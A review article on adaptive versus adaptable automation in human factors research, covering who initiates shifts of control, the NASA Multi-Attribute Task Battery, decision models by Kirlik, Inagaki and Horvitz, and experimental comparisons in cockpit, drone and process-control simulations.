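# Adaptive versus adaptable automation: experiments on who should start a change of control

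## What adaptive and adaptable automation are, and what the experiments measure

Adaptive and adaptable automation both change how much of a task a machine does while the task is under way. The system starts the change in adaptive automation, while the operator starts it in adaptable automation. The distinction comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of the research on it concerns aviation.

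In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested both adaptive and adaptable automation with three tasks on one desktop computer screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting green circle on cross hairs, and number keys to turn eight pumps on and off so that two fuel tanks stayed at 2,500 gallons. They also watched four gauges, because occasionally a pointer strayed too far and the automatic correction failed. The computer could take over one of these tasks, the tracking with the joystick.

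In the adaptive version, electrodes on her scalp record her brain's electrical activity (EEG). Every two seconds, software computes an "engagement index", 20 × beta / (alpha + theta), from the power in these three frequency bands over the previous 20 seconds. Her baseline comes from an earlier 20-minute practice session. When the index departs from that baseline, the tracking task switches between manual and automatic without any action from her.

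The adaptable version uses no electrodes. When she feels her performance slipping, she presses the space bar, and the computer does the tracking for 10 seconds before she takes over the joystick again. The 10 seconds match the average length of an automatic spell in the adaptive version, so the help is much the same in both. Her control is still only partial, since a timer ends each spell she starts.

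### Who starts the shift

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, credit Opperman (1994) with separating adaptations under human control (adaptable) from those outside it (adaptive). The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes roughly the same distinction. People activate adaptable automation, or change its level, as they work. Adaptive automation changes by itself, according to time, the person's performance or state, or another characteristic that designers chose beforehand.

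Mark Scerbo, one of the psychologists behind the experiment above, defined "adaptive" more broadly. In his 2001 taxonomy, only the user can start a change in an adaptable system, whereas both the user and the system can in a truly adaptive one. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, likewise describes pilot and system as sharing control over changes. In most experiments, including Scerbo's own, the word has a narrower meaning: only the system starts the shifts. In Scerbo's adaptive condition, for example, the EEG signal alone switched control of the tracking task. A system in which either side can start a shift is better called mixed-initiative. The distinction matters because findings about people who could not start a shift themselves may not hold for people who could.

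Both schemes contrast with static automation, in which designers fix the division of work in advance. The boundary is not always clear. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable automation because the pilot can adjust it at any time. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) classifies the same autopilot as static because its level doesn't change unless the pilot intervenes. The first classification is more natural if the criterion is who starts a change during operation, since a pilot who engages the autopilot in mid-flight has started a change of control.

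### How much the machine does, and which part

Who starts a shift of control is separate from how much the machine does afterwards. The usual measure of how much the machine does is the level of automation, and the best-known scale is the one Thomas Sheridan of MIT published in 1987, which Prinzel reproduces. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules require it at level 9. At level 10 it leaves the human out altogether.

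Levels 5 and 6 are especially relevant when the action is itself a change of control. At level 5, the machine proposes to take over and waits for the operator's approval, which is a consent design. At level 6, it takes over unless the operator objects in time, which is a veto design. Both fall between purely adaptive and purely adaptable automation. Prinzel reports a consensus that adaptive automation can operate anywhere from level 3 to level 9, so a reader can infer very little from the label "adaptive" about how much the machine does.

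A single scale also doesn't show which part of a task has moved between the operator and the automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the fuel task, these would be reading the tank levels, working out which tank will soon fall short, picking a pump and switching it on. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. One system might forecast the shortage and let the operator choose the pump, while another might run the pumps without showing her any information.

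Feigh and colleagues object that this model's levels of automation leave out who has the authority to change how a task is done and who answers for the outcome. These can be different parties, as when a system takes over a job for which the pilot remains responsible. Feigh and colleagues also cite Miller and Parasuraman's 2007 argument that four stages are too coarse, because real tasks break down into nested subtasks and automation may apply to only some of them. A more practical concern is that researchers comparing adaptive with adaptable automation cannot attribute a difference between groups to who started the shifts if one group's automation also works at a higher level or covers a different stage.

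An adaptive system needs a trigger, the event, measurement or rule that makes it shift control. Bailey and colleagues list five kinds. Critical events, such as an emergency, suit advance planning but don't show how the operator is coping. Measured performance does, but a system triggered by errors can only react to them. Models of the operator are used to compare a person's actions with those expected in that situation. Physiological signals such as EEG or heart rate variability can be recorded continuously, even when the operator is thinking hard and pressing nothing. Hybrid methods combine several of these sources. Feigh and colleagues classify triggers differently and add the state of the machine, the phase of the mission, the time and the location. They also remark that earlier researchers concentrated on what should switch automation on and said much less about how long it should last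 or what should switch it off.

### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The tracking, fuel and gauge tasks come from NASA software used throughout this research. Comstock and Arnegard (1992) describe it in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*. They designed it to resemble what aircrew do but to be simple enough for people who have never flown. That simplicity explains much of its appeal, since few laboratories have pilots available.

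The original battery has four tasks that run at the same time. In system monitoring, the participant watches two warning lights and four dials and presses a key when something is abnormal. In tracking, she uses a joystick. In communications, a voice reads out call signs, and she must pick out her own and retune a radio. In resource management, she refills two main fuel tanks from four others. The main tanks drain at 800 units a minute by default, and pumps can fail without warning. Another window shows upcoming activity in the tracking and communications tasks, up to eight minutes ahead. Tracking and resource management each have an automatic mode, and a label on the screen shows when it is on.

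Later versions keep the same four tasks. Santiago-Espada, Myer and Latorella updated the battery for NASA as MATB-II, which can automate only the tracking task. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes a US Army version that can run both adaptive and adaptable automation in one program. The operator can switch the automation of each task on or off, and a flashing light can prompt her to do so. The experimenter can also program forced handovers, which begin at a set time or when performance drops below a threshold. The operator cannot cancel them until the time is up or her performance has steadied.

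The tests that share this name are therefore rather different. The fuel target is 2,500 units in the original and 2,000 in the Army version. The experiment by Bailey and colleagues changed the monitoring task so that the computer corrected most of the stray pointers, and participants had to catch the 10% or 35% of cases in which it failed. Raw scores from two studies that used the battery may not be comparable.

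### What the experiments measure

Performance is easy to measure because the software logs it. Typical scores are the average distance of the circle from the cross hairs, the squared deviation of the tank levels from their target, and the share of gauge failures that the participant caught. The other outcomes concern the operator's mental state, and each measure of them has a weakness.

Experiments usually measure workload, the mental demand of a task, with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. In Comstock and Arnegard's setup, participants rate six factors from 0 to 100 in steps of five: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They also see all 15 pairs of factors and pick the one in each pair that mattered more to their experience of workload. Overall workload is the sum of *w* × *r* across the six factors, divided by 15,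 where *r* is the rating of a factor and *w* is the number of times the participant picked it. Someone who rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its pairs gets 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, from that factor.

Two people can thus reach the same total for different reasons, one through frustration and the other through physical effort. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* reports general agreement that workload has many sides and that no single measure is likely to capture it. Timing is also a problem. Bailey and colleagues gave the questionnaire once, after three 15-minute trials, so one score covered the whole session, including any spikes around the shifts. In the Army battery, participants instead give a rating from 1 to 10 at regular intervals while they do the tasks. This captures changes over time but gives them one more thing to attend to.

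Mica Endsley's standard definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies adopt, is perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Researchers often test it by blanking the screen and asking operators about the situation. Bailey and colleagues asked participants at the end of each trial to report the current values of five displays, and scored the proportion they got right. This is more objective than asking people how aware they felt. But remembering a value such as the oil pressure belongs to the first part of Endsley's definition, and an operator could do well on it without any idea of where the aircraft was heading.

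Trust is even harder to measure. The National Academies use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers can ask operators about this attitude or infer it from their behaviour. The Army battery suits the second approach because an experimenter can set how reliably the automation performs each task and then watch when operators switch it on. But behaviour is an imperfect measure of trust, since an overloaded operator may hand a task to automation she does not trust. A related questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, asks before the experiment about attitudes to everyday automated devices. It measures a general tendency to rely on automation, not trust in the system used in the experiment.

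A mode error is an action that would suit a different automation setting from the one in force. For example, an operator makes a mode error if she turns her attention to the fuel pumps after the 10 seconds of automatic tracking have run out, believing that the computer is still tracking. To count such errors, an experimenter must compare what the operator did with a log of which setting was in force at each moment. Situation awareness scores are a poor substitute because a participant can recall every gauge correctly and still be wrong about whether the tracking is automatic.

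Many of these comparisons need a yoked control group, in which each participant receives the same schedule of shifts as a matched participant in the main group but has no influence on it. Because both people get the same amount of automation at the same times, a difference between them cannot come from one having had more help. In the adaptive experiment, another person's brain activity triggered the yoked participants' shifts, so the comparison tests whether matching the shifts to a person's own state helps. In the adaptable experiment, another person's key presses triggered them. That comparison is harder to interpret because the yoked participants had no decisions to make but also had no warning of the shifts, and these two effects could push their workload in opposite directions.

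### Two opposed expectations

The case for letting the system start the shift is that the operator who most needs help has the least attention left to ask for it. William Rouse argued in 1988, in a passage that Prinzel quotes, that changes in aiding would quite likely have to be initiated by the aid "rather than by the human whose excess task ..." created the need. Feigh and colleagues note that operator-initiated automation takes time and attention that may not be available, and the aviation review by Vogl and colleagues describes the choice as an additional task that can intrude on an already overtaxed pilot. Bailey and colleagues accordingly predicted that their adaptive system would do better than the adaptable one on performance, workload and situation awareness, but noted that hardly anyone had compared the two directly.

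The opposing case, for adaptable automation, starts with the operator's responsibility. In 1994 Charles Billings and David Woods called adaptive automation, as it then stood, a potentially serious threat to the authority pilots need to answer for the safety of a flight. Billings wanted automation that operators could predict and monitor, and that kept them informed. An operator who starts a change of control herself knows that it has happened and why, and she can hold off when the moment is wrong. Gloria Calhoun, a US Air Force researcher, later argued for adaptable automation on similar grounds. The effort of deciding may even be worthwhile if it keeps the operator thinking about the state of the system.

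Supporters of system-initiated shifts expect them to improve situation awareness because the operator has attention to spare, and supporters of operator-initiated shifts expect the same benefit because the operator made the change herself. The disagreement is about how much effort it takes to decide when to shift and how much it takes to keep track of shifts that someone else has decided. How hard it is to keep track depends heavily on what triggers the shift. An operator can learn to anticipate a handover that always comes at the same phase of a flight, but she cannot anticipate a shift triggered by her engagement index, because she cannot see it.

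## Decision models of who should start a shift

Whether an operator should start a shift herself depends partly on the burden of doing so. Kirlik (1991) calculated that burden for a simulated helicopter mission in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, a NASA-funded report that became a journal article in 1993. The operator flew a scout helicopter with a joystick and typed orders to four other helicopters. An autopilot could fly the scout while she typed, and its designers expected her to switch it on whenever she typed and off afterwards. None of the five people who did the mission alone used it that way, and Kirlik wanted to know whether they were right not to.

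### When switching on an aid does not pay

Switching an aid on takes attention, so it is worthwhile only if the aid then saves more attention than that. If set-up takes *c* seconds and the aid saves *s* seconds of attention for every second it runs, a busy spell must last longer than *c* / *s* seconds. Suppose set-up takes 4 seconds and the aid saves 0.3 seconds per second. In a 10-second busy spell, the aid saves the operator 3 seconds but takes 4 to set up, so she does better to leave it off. The spell would have to last more than about 13 seconds for the aid to save her attention overall.

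Kirlik's own model counts points instead of attention. It is a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a set of states, with a choice of actions in each state and a rate of earnings for each choice. The four states depend on whether the operator or the autopilot is flying and whether an order needs typing. In every state the operator can choose manual control or the autopilot. The autopilot earns 1 point per second whether or not she is typing. Flying by hand earns *M* points per second, but nothing while she types, since the helicopter then coasts to a stop. She also earns nothing while switching the autopilot on or off. If an order is waiting while she sets up the autopilot, she loses *P* points per second.

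The model has six parameters. Three describe the task: the length of a typing session, the time between sessions and the penalty *P*. The other three describe the aid: the time to engage it, the time to disengage it, and *M*, which compares manual flying with the autopilot. Kirlik fixed the typing sessions at 10 seconds, the gaps between them at 40 seconds and disengagement at 1 second. He varied the engagement time from 0.5 to 10 seconds, *M* from 0.5 to 2.5 and *P* from 0 to 10, and computed the best policy for each combination.

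His rates are simple enough to work out the main policies by hand. Leaving the autopilot on all the time earns 1 point per second. Flying by hand all the time earns *M* for 40 seconds in every 50, or 0.8*M*. An operator who switches for each typing session goes through a cycle of 40 seconds of manual flying, *E* seconds of set-up, 10 seconds of typing with the autopilot on and 1 second of disengagement. She earns on average

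(40*M* + 10 − *P* × *E*) / (51 + *E*)

points per second. Take an operator who flies 1.4 times as well as the autopilot, and assume that delay costs nothing. She earns 1.12 if she always flies by hand. Switching earns her 1.27 if set-up takes one second, but the advantage disappears when set-up takes about 8 seconds, which is Kirlik's estimate of the real figure in the experiment. With a delay penalty of 5 points per second, switching pays only if set-up takes less than about one and a half seconds.

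Kirlik concluded that the operators who used only the autopilot, or only the joystick, may have been acting appropriately, given a poorly designed aid. He relied on a high penalty for delay, which he admits he could not measure precisely, and he describes only a minority of the typing sessions as urgent. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the penalty. With an 8-second set-up and no penalty, his rates imply that switching beats the better of the two constant policies by at most 2%, a gain few operators would notice.

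By the same formula, if the system started the shift by engaging the autopilot whenever the operator began to type, *E* would fall to zero and her earnings would rise from 1.12 to 1.29. In this task, however, the operator had to set up the autopilot by choosing a destination on a map, and a system that started the shift would still have needed that destination. Automatic engagement therefore saves time only when the system can infer the settings the operator would have entered.

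Kirlik's model describes what a well-adapted operator should do, and he does not claim that people reason this way. The model applies one rule to every typing session, although real sessions lasted between 5 and 15 seconds. An operator who could tell long sessions from short ones might do better by switching only for the long ones.

### An engine alarm during take-off

A delay in starting a shift loses Kirlik's operator some points, but on a runway it can lead to the loss of the aircraft. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, summarises his 1997–2000 analyses of an engine failure during the take-off run. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. Below V1, the pilot should abort the take-off. Once the aircraft has reached V1, she should continue and make an emergency landing afterwards. She has one or two seconds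 to notice the alarm, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles.

A computer could apply this rule almost instantly, but the sensor can give a false alarm. The pilot may recognise one, but not reliably, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. Sometimes she cannot tell whether the alarm is right, and hesitates. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that a related analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) considered only the accuracy of decisions. Inagaki's analysis also considers the time available for a response.

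Inagaki compares expected losses once the alarm has sounded, multiplying the loss from each possible mistake by its probability. The version here is a simplified reconstruction with illustrative numbers, not his own equations. Let *q* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, here 0.8, and *h* the probability that the pilot is still undecided when she needs to act, here 0.25. An unnecessary abort carries a loss of *F* = 10. A late response to a genuine failure carries a loss of *L*, which is 2 at low speed, where plenty of runway remains, but 100 just below V1. Assume for now that a pilot who decides in time decides correctly, and that a correct, prompt decision carries no loss.

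If only the pilot has authority, a loss occurs only when she hesitates over a genuine alarm, so the expected loss is *q* × *h* × *L*. If only the computer has authority and it aborts at every alarm, a loss occurs whenever the alarm is false, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *F*. They could also share authority, with the pilot deciding if she can and the computer aborting if she is still undecided at the last moment. A loss then occurs only when she hesitates over a false alarm, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *h* × *F*.

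| Who has authority | Expected loss far below V1 | Expected loss just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 0.4 | 20 |
| Computer alone | 2 | 2 |
| Pilot first, computer if she is undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At low speed the pilot should keep full authority, because the computer's unnecessary aborts would do slightly more harm than her delays. Just below V1 the computer should step in if she hesitates. Letting it step in becomes the better choice when *L* exceeds *F* × (1 − *q*) / *q*, which is 2.5 with these numbers. The probability of hesitation, *h*, isn't in that formula, so it affects how much the choice matters but not which choice is better.

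The results depend heavily on the assumption that a pilot who decides in time is always right. Just below V1, a 2% chance that she dismisses a genuine alarm as false adds 0.8 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.6 to the expected loss under shared authority, making that option slightly worse than leaving the decision to the computer. By contrast, with a poor sensor for which only one alarm in twenty is genuine, the pilot alone does best even just below V1, with an expected loss of 1.25, compared with 2.4 for shared authority and 9.5 for the computer.

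Inagaki concludes that the pilot must have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer must have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between the two, the answer depends on the situation. He describes this as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to a human. The proof is mathematical, so it holds if his assumptions do, and the boundaries between the speed ranges depend on estimates of error rates and losses. Still, it is a serious objection to the principle that the human must always have final authority. Anyone who defends that principle near V1 has to argue that pilots hardly ever hesitate, that alarms are mostly false, or that human authority is worth keeping even if it leads to more accidents.

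The message "Engine failure" means "abort" before V1 and "continue" after it, and Inagaki notes that pilots sometimes misinterpret it. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999), a display reading "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But according to Inagaki's later summary, the better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass to the computer.

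The best design also depends on whether the designer wants to minimise time or workload. Inagaki reports a simulation, by Furukawa, Niwa and himself, of the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. It compared a consent design (level 5 on Sheridan's scale), a veto design (level 6) and a computer that acts first and then informs the operator (level 7). The veto design completed the procedure fastest on average, while level 7 produced the lowest workload. No operators took part, and the workload figures came from software that estimates how much simultaneous tasks compete for the same mental resources.

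### Warning the driver or braking for her

A machine can also leave the action to the person and only warn her. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a warning with automatic braking when the car in front slows sharply and the driver does not react. The computer has to recognise that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is not braking, and it can be wrong about either. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that automatic braking prevents the accident is

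P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking).

A warning adds a third factor, the probability that the driver responds to it in time. Since this probability cannot exceed 1, a warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking. With illustrative values of 0.95 and 0.98 for the computer's two factors and 0.7 for the driver's, braking prevents 93% of accidents and a warning prevents 65%.

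Both designs respond to false alarms equally often, but a false warning is a nuisance that may lead the driver to distrust the system, while unnecessary braking may cause a car behind to hit her. The formulas also leave out how often danger arises, which matters because danger is rare. Suppose that the computer checks the road 1,000 times while the driver is not braking, that the situation is unsafe on one of those occasions, and that the computer mistakes 1% of safe situations for unsafe ones. It will brake correctly about once and wrongly about ten times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much greater the loss from a missed emergency is than the loss from an unnecessary stop.

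Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce its false alarms by waiting as long as possible before it assesses the situation. But a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking can wait longer because it doesn't need to leave time for a human response. A comparison of error rates alone would not show this advantage of machine-initiated control.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

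Everyone on an aircraft wants a safe take-off, so the only uncertainty is about the engine. Often, though, the user's goal is uncertain. Horvitz, at Microsoft Research, worked out a rule for such cases in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system, LookOut, read a user's open email and estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to look at her calendar or arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or drafted the appointment without asking.

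The choice between acting and doing nothing has four possible outcomes, since the user either has the goal *G* or does not. Horvitz writes *u*(A,G) for the value of acting when she has the goal, and *u*(A,¬G) for the value of acting when she does not. The corresponding values of doing nothing are *u*(¬A,G) and *u*(¬A,¬G). The expected values are then

acting: *p* × *u*(A,G) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(A,¬G)

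doing nothing: *p* × *u*(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(¬A,¬G)

Only the differences between outcomes matter. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, *u*(A,G) − *u*(¬A,G), and *C* the harm of acting when she does not, *u*(¬A,¬G) − *u*(A,¬G). Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, and so when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The system's third option is to ask the user. Horvitz lets the value of a question depend on whether the user has the goal. In the simplest case, a question carries the same penalty *K* whether or not the user has the goal, and the system then follows the user's answer. Compared with doing nothing, asking is worth *p* × *B* − *K*, and acting without asking is worth *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*. Asking therefore beats doing nothing when *p* > *K* / *B*. Acting beats asking when (1 − *p*) × *C* < *K*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *K* /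 *C*.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a correct action adds 4 to the total value, a wrong one subtracts 6 and asking a question subtracts 1. The system should do nothing if *p* is below 1/4 = 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, and act if it is higher. If the system could not ask, it should act whenever *p* exceeded 6/10 = 0.6. Asking helps most at *p* = 0.6, where it is worth 1.4 and both acting and doing nothing are worth 0.

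When the action is a shift of control, a system that asks first is using a consent design, and the example shows how such a design can fail. As *K* rises, the range of *p* in which the system should ask narrows, and at *K* = 2.4 it disappears. A question might burden an overloaded pilot that much. The system should then take over if *p* exceeds 0.6 and otherwise leave her alone. This is a numerical version of Rouse's argument for machine-initiated help, which is that a request for consent burdens the operator most when she is busiest.

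High workload isn't always a reason to act, however. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deeply absorbed in something else. If *C* doubles from 6 to 12, the threshold for a system that cannot ask rises from 0.6 to 0.75. He also notes that a user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to do something she wants. If that raises *B* from 4 to 8, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.43. A busy operator may be both absorbed and in a hurry, so the designer cannot tell from workload alone which way to move the threshold.

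LookOut also had to time its offers. Horvitz's group recorded how long several users spent on a message before they turned to their calendars. The time increased with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If a user didn't answer a question, LookOut withdrew it after a wait that depended on *p*. Users could also start the service themselves by clicking an icon. LookOut decided when to act unprompted, but users could control how high *p* had to be by setting the costs or the thresholds. The designer of a cockpit or a control room could offer the operator the same arrangement.

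All of this depends on a good estimate of *p*. The LookOut classifier learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If relevant messages make up a smaller share of a real inbox, a classifier trained this way will overestimate *p* unless its designers correct for the difference, and the system will interrupt too often even if its thresholds are right. The same applies to an adaptive cockpit tested mostly on emergencies.

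### What the models leave out

The models treat each shift as a separate event with a loss at that moment, so they leave out effects that build up or appear later, such as surprise. Inagaki describes an operator who believes that one condition triggered the automation when a slightly different one did, and who therefore expects the wrong behaviour from it. None of the three formulas includes a term for how well she can predict the automation. By these calculations, a complicated rule that takes speed, sensor reliability and the pilot's hesitation into account will have a lower expected loss than a simple one. But a pilot with two seconds to act may be better off with the simple rule if she can remember who has authority under it.

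Kirlik's model also leaves out loss of skill. It has *M* as a constant, but an operator who leaves the flying to the autopilot for months may get worse at it. Her *M* then falls, which strengthens the model's case for using the autopilot. The model's advice could be correct every day and still produce an operator who cannot cope when the autopilot fails, and the model does not include such failures either.

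People may not accept the best policy. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, argue that social and motivational processes, as well as cognitive ones, lead people to use aids too little or too much. A model based on time and accuracy covers only some of these processes. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, concede that even where automation with changing authority is necessary for safety, it is not obvious that people will accept it. Resentment may also depend on what the machine does, not just on how often it is wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture, from simulator experiments, that drivers accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Horvitz's *C* could include the annoyance of one unwanted action, but not the possibility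 that repeated unwanted actions make the user switch the system off.

Responsibility is the hardest factor to express as a loss. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, under which every driver must have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". They argue that it may be unwise to blame a person for an accident that left almost no time to respond, just because she had all the authority. But giving the machine authority does not settle who is responsible for its mistakes, and the expected loss is the same whoever is responsible. A designer could add a penalty for actions that the operator did not choose but must still defend, though someone would have to decide its size. Kirlik could not put a precise figure on a few seconds' delay even in a laboratory game with a score.

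## Direct comparisons in cockpit, process-control and drone simulations

The decision models assume a value for the effort of starting a shift, but only an experiment can measure it. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) lists operator control versus computer control among the research areas of a US Navy programme on cockpit automation. Four later experiments gave conflicting results. In the flight and drone simulations, operators who had to start the shifts themselves reported more workload. In the process-control and robotic-arm experiments, an adaptive scheme burdened operators more.

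### When choosing adds to the work

Bailey and colleagues ran two experiments with the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks. Each experiment had 40 students, and they analysed the results of 36. In the first, half of the participants used the adaptive version, with its EEG trigger. In the second, half used the adaptable version and could press the space bar as often as they thought necessary. The other participants in each experiment were yoked controls.

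The averages for the four groups are below. Lower is better for both kinds of error and for workload.

| Group | Tracking error | Fuel error | Gauge failures caught | Displays recalled | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (own EEG) | 29.8 | 159.8 | 87% | 68% | 58.6 |
| Yoked to the adaptive group | 28.1 | 146.3 | 77% | 61% | 63.3 |
| Adaptable (own key presses) | 33.6 | 182.8 | 89% | 64% | 73.5 |
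| Yoked to the adaptable group | 27.2 | 127.7 | 82% | 71% | 60.5 |

The first experiment found no statistically significant differences between the two groups. In the second, people who controlled the automation had 43% more error on the fuel task than the yoked group (p = 0.002) and rated their workload 13 points higher (p = 0.016). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if control of the automation had no effect. Because of the yoked design, the extra workload must come from having control, which means that deciding when to shift added more workload than the unannounced shifts did.

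Bailey and colleagues attribute the result to an extra task. An operator who can call for help has to keep checking whether she needs it, which takes attention away from the fuel tanks. Most operators used the automation only about 7% of the time, or about 19 key presses in 45 minutes, which is little effort. If the explanation is right, most of the burden came from the checking, and a more convenient button would do little to reduce it.

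Operators who switched more often also tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues take this as further evidence that calling for automation uses attention. But participants were supposed to press the key when they felt their performance slipping, so the worst trackers would have pressed it most often even if pressing took no attention. The evidence for the relationship with workload is also weaker than reported. The reported statistics imply 54 data points, one for each trial by the 18 participants, although each participant rated workload only once. With 18 independent points and the same strength of relationship, the p-value would be about 0.02, not below 0.001 as reported.

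A worse fuel score may also reflect a change of priorities rather than worse performance overall, because people who do several tasks at once are constantly deciding which to neglect. The adaptable group caught slightly more gauge failures than its yoked group, though the difference was not significant. Morrison describes a Navy experiment in which people improved on a classification task when a separate tracking task moved faster, apparently because they had changed their tracking strategy.

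Pressure from one task may also have led people to ask for help with another. In the second experiment, participants with the less reliable gauge system switched control of the tracking task nearly twice as often as the others. The difference was not significant, but it goes against Rouse's argument that overloaded operators have too little attention left to ask for help. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the extra switching hurt their performance, since participants who had the unreliable gauges and tended to trust automation did especially badly on the fuel task.

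### Comparing the brain signal with the space bar

In their NASA manuscript, Bailey and colleagues found one significant difference between the adaptive and adaptable groups. Workload averaged 58.6 with the brain signal and 73.5 with the space bar (p = 0.006). *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), the version published in *Human Factors*, also reports better awareness of the gauge settings under the adaptive system. In the manuscript, the corresponding figures for recall of the displays were 68% and 64%, which did not differ significantly. The awareness difference appears in only one account, so it deserves less confidence than the workload difference, which appears in both. The published claim is also limited to the perceptual level of situation awareness, the first part of Endsley's definition.

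The two groups came from separate experiments and only one wore electrodes, so they might have differed for other reasons. The yoked groups provide a check because neither controlled anything. Their workload ratings were close, at 63.3 and 60.5, which suggests that the two samples of students were similar. The brain-triggered group's rating was about 5 points below that of its yoked group, which could easily be chance, while the adaptable group's was 13 points above that of its own. Most of the 15-point gap between the brain-triggered and adaptable groups therefore comes from the added workload of choosing, not from a benefit of the brain signal.

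The same comparison also rules out the explanation that the adaptable operators were overloaded because they automated so little. Their yoked partners had equally little automation but reported much less workload.

The brain signal did seem to help participants who scored high on the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, the questionnaire on attitudes to automation. Overall, Bailey and colleagues found that high scorers recalled 54.5% of the displays and low scorers 73.3%. Most of this gap came from the yoked group. Among people whose own EEG triggered the shifts, high and low scorers had similar awareness. The researchers had predicted that the adaptive system would help high scorers most, which makes the finding more credible than an unexpected one. But each combination of group and attitude contained only about nine people.

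### Choosing a level of automation for drones

The drone experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012) also found a drawback to letting people choose the level of automation, along with some benefits. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Ruff and Calhoun's 2013 report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises the experiment. Participants supervised several simulated drones, a job that in this simulator includes assigning drones to new targets, rerouting them and analysing their images. Every participant worked under both schemes. In the adaptive trials, the software changed the level of automation for image analysis based on the participant's performance. In the adaptable trials, participants could change the level themselves at any time in an on-screen window.

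Adaptable control raised workload, and participants took slightly longer to analyse the images. But they did slightly better on a separate change-detection task and were more confident in their decisions. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating keeps operators involved and alert to the unexpected. Supporters of adaptable automation had predicted this benefit, although a slight improvement on one task is modest support for it.

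The delay in image analysis could come from the effort of managing the automation, as Ruff and Calhoun argue, but the level people chose may also have contributed. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, which let them veto recommendations, while less extraverted participants chose a medium level, which required their consent. Someone who has to approve every recommendation will probably take longer than someone who can let most of them pass, regardless of who set the level.

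Ruff and Calhoun describe the correlation with extraversion as very strong. Other traits may matter too. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) examined how attentional control, the ability to direct and hold attention, affects the level of automation a person prefers. But such links may not carry over from one task to another. In an experiment with 12 people on the same drone simulator, Ruff and Calhoun found that participants who scored high on a trait labelled "Emotion" did the routing task more accurately at both levels of automation. They allocated work to the drones more accurately only when the level of automation was high.

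If personality does influence the choice, operators with identical controls will use different amounts of automation. Averaging their results then combines the effect of being able to choose with the effects of what they chose. Kidwell and colleagues had every participant use both schemes, which removes stable differences between people from the comparison, but the same person could still have had different levels of automation in each.

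### When the machine's shifts are the burden

Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, cite two experiments in which shifts of control started by the system raised workload. Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) ran the first with 36 people. After three hours of training, participants spent four hours with AutoCAMS, a highly automated process-control simulation based on a spacecraft's life-support system. They worked partly in quiet and partly under noise meant to create stress.

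Each participant used one of three schemes for shifting control. Events in the simulation triggered the shifts in one adaptive scheme, and the participant's own performance triggered them in the other. In the adaptable scheme, participants shifted control themselves.

No scheme produced clearly better performance than the others. The adaptable group managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence than either adaptive group. The performance-based group reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two. The system started the shifts in both adaptive schemes, so the loss of control over shifts cannot alone explain why the performance-based group felt worse than the other adaptive group.

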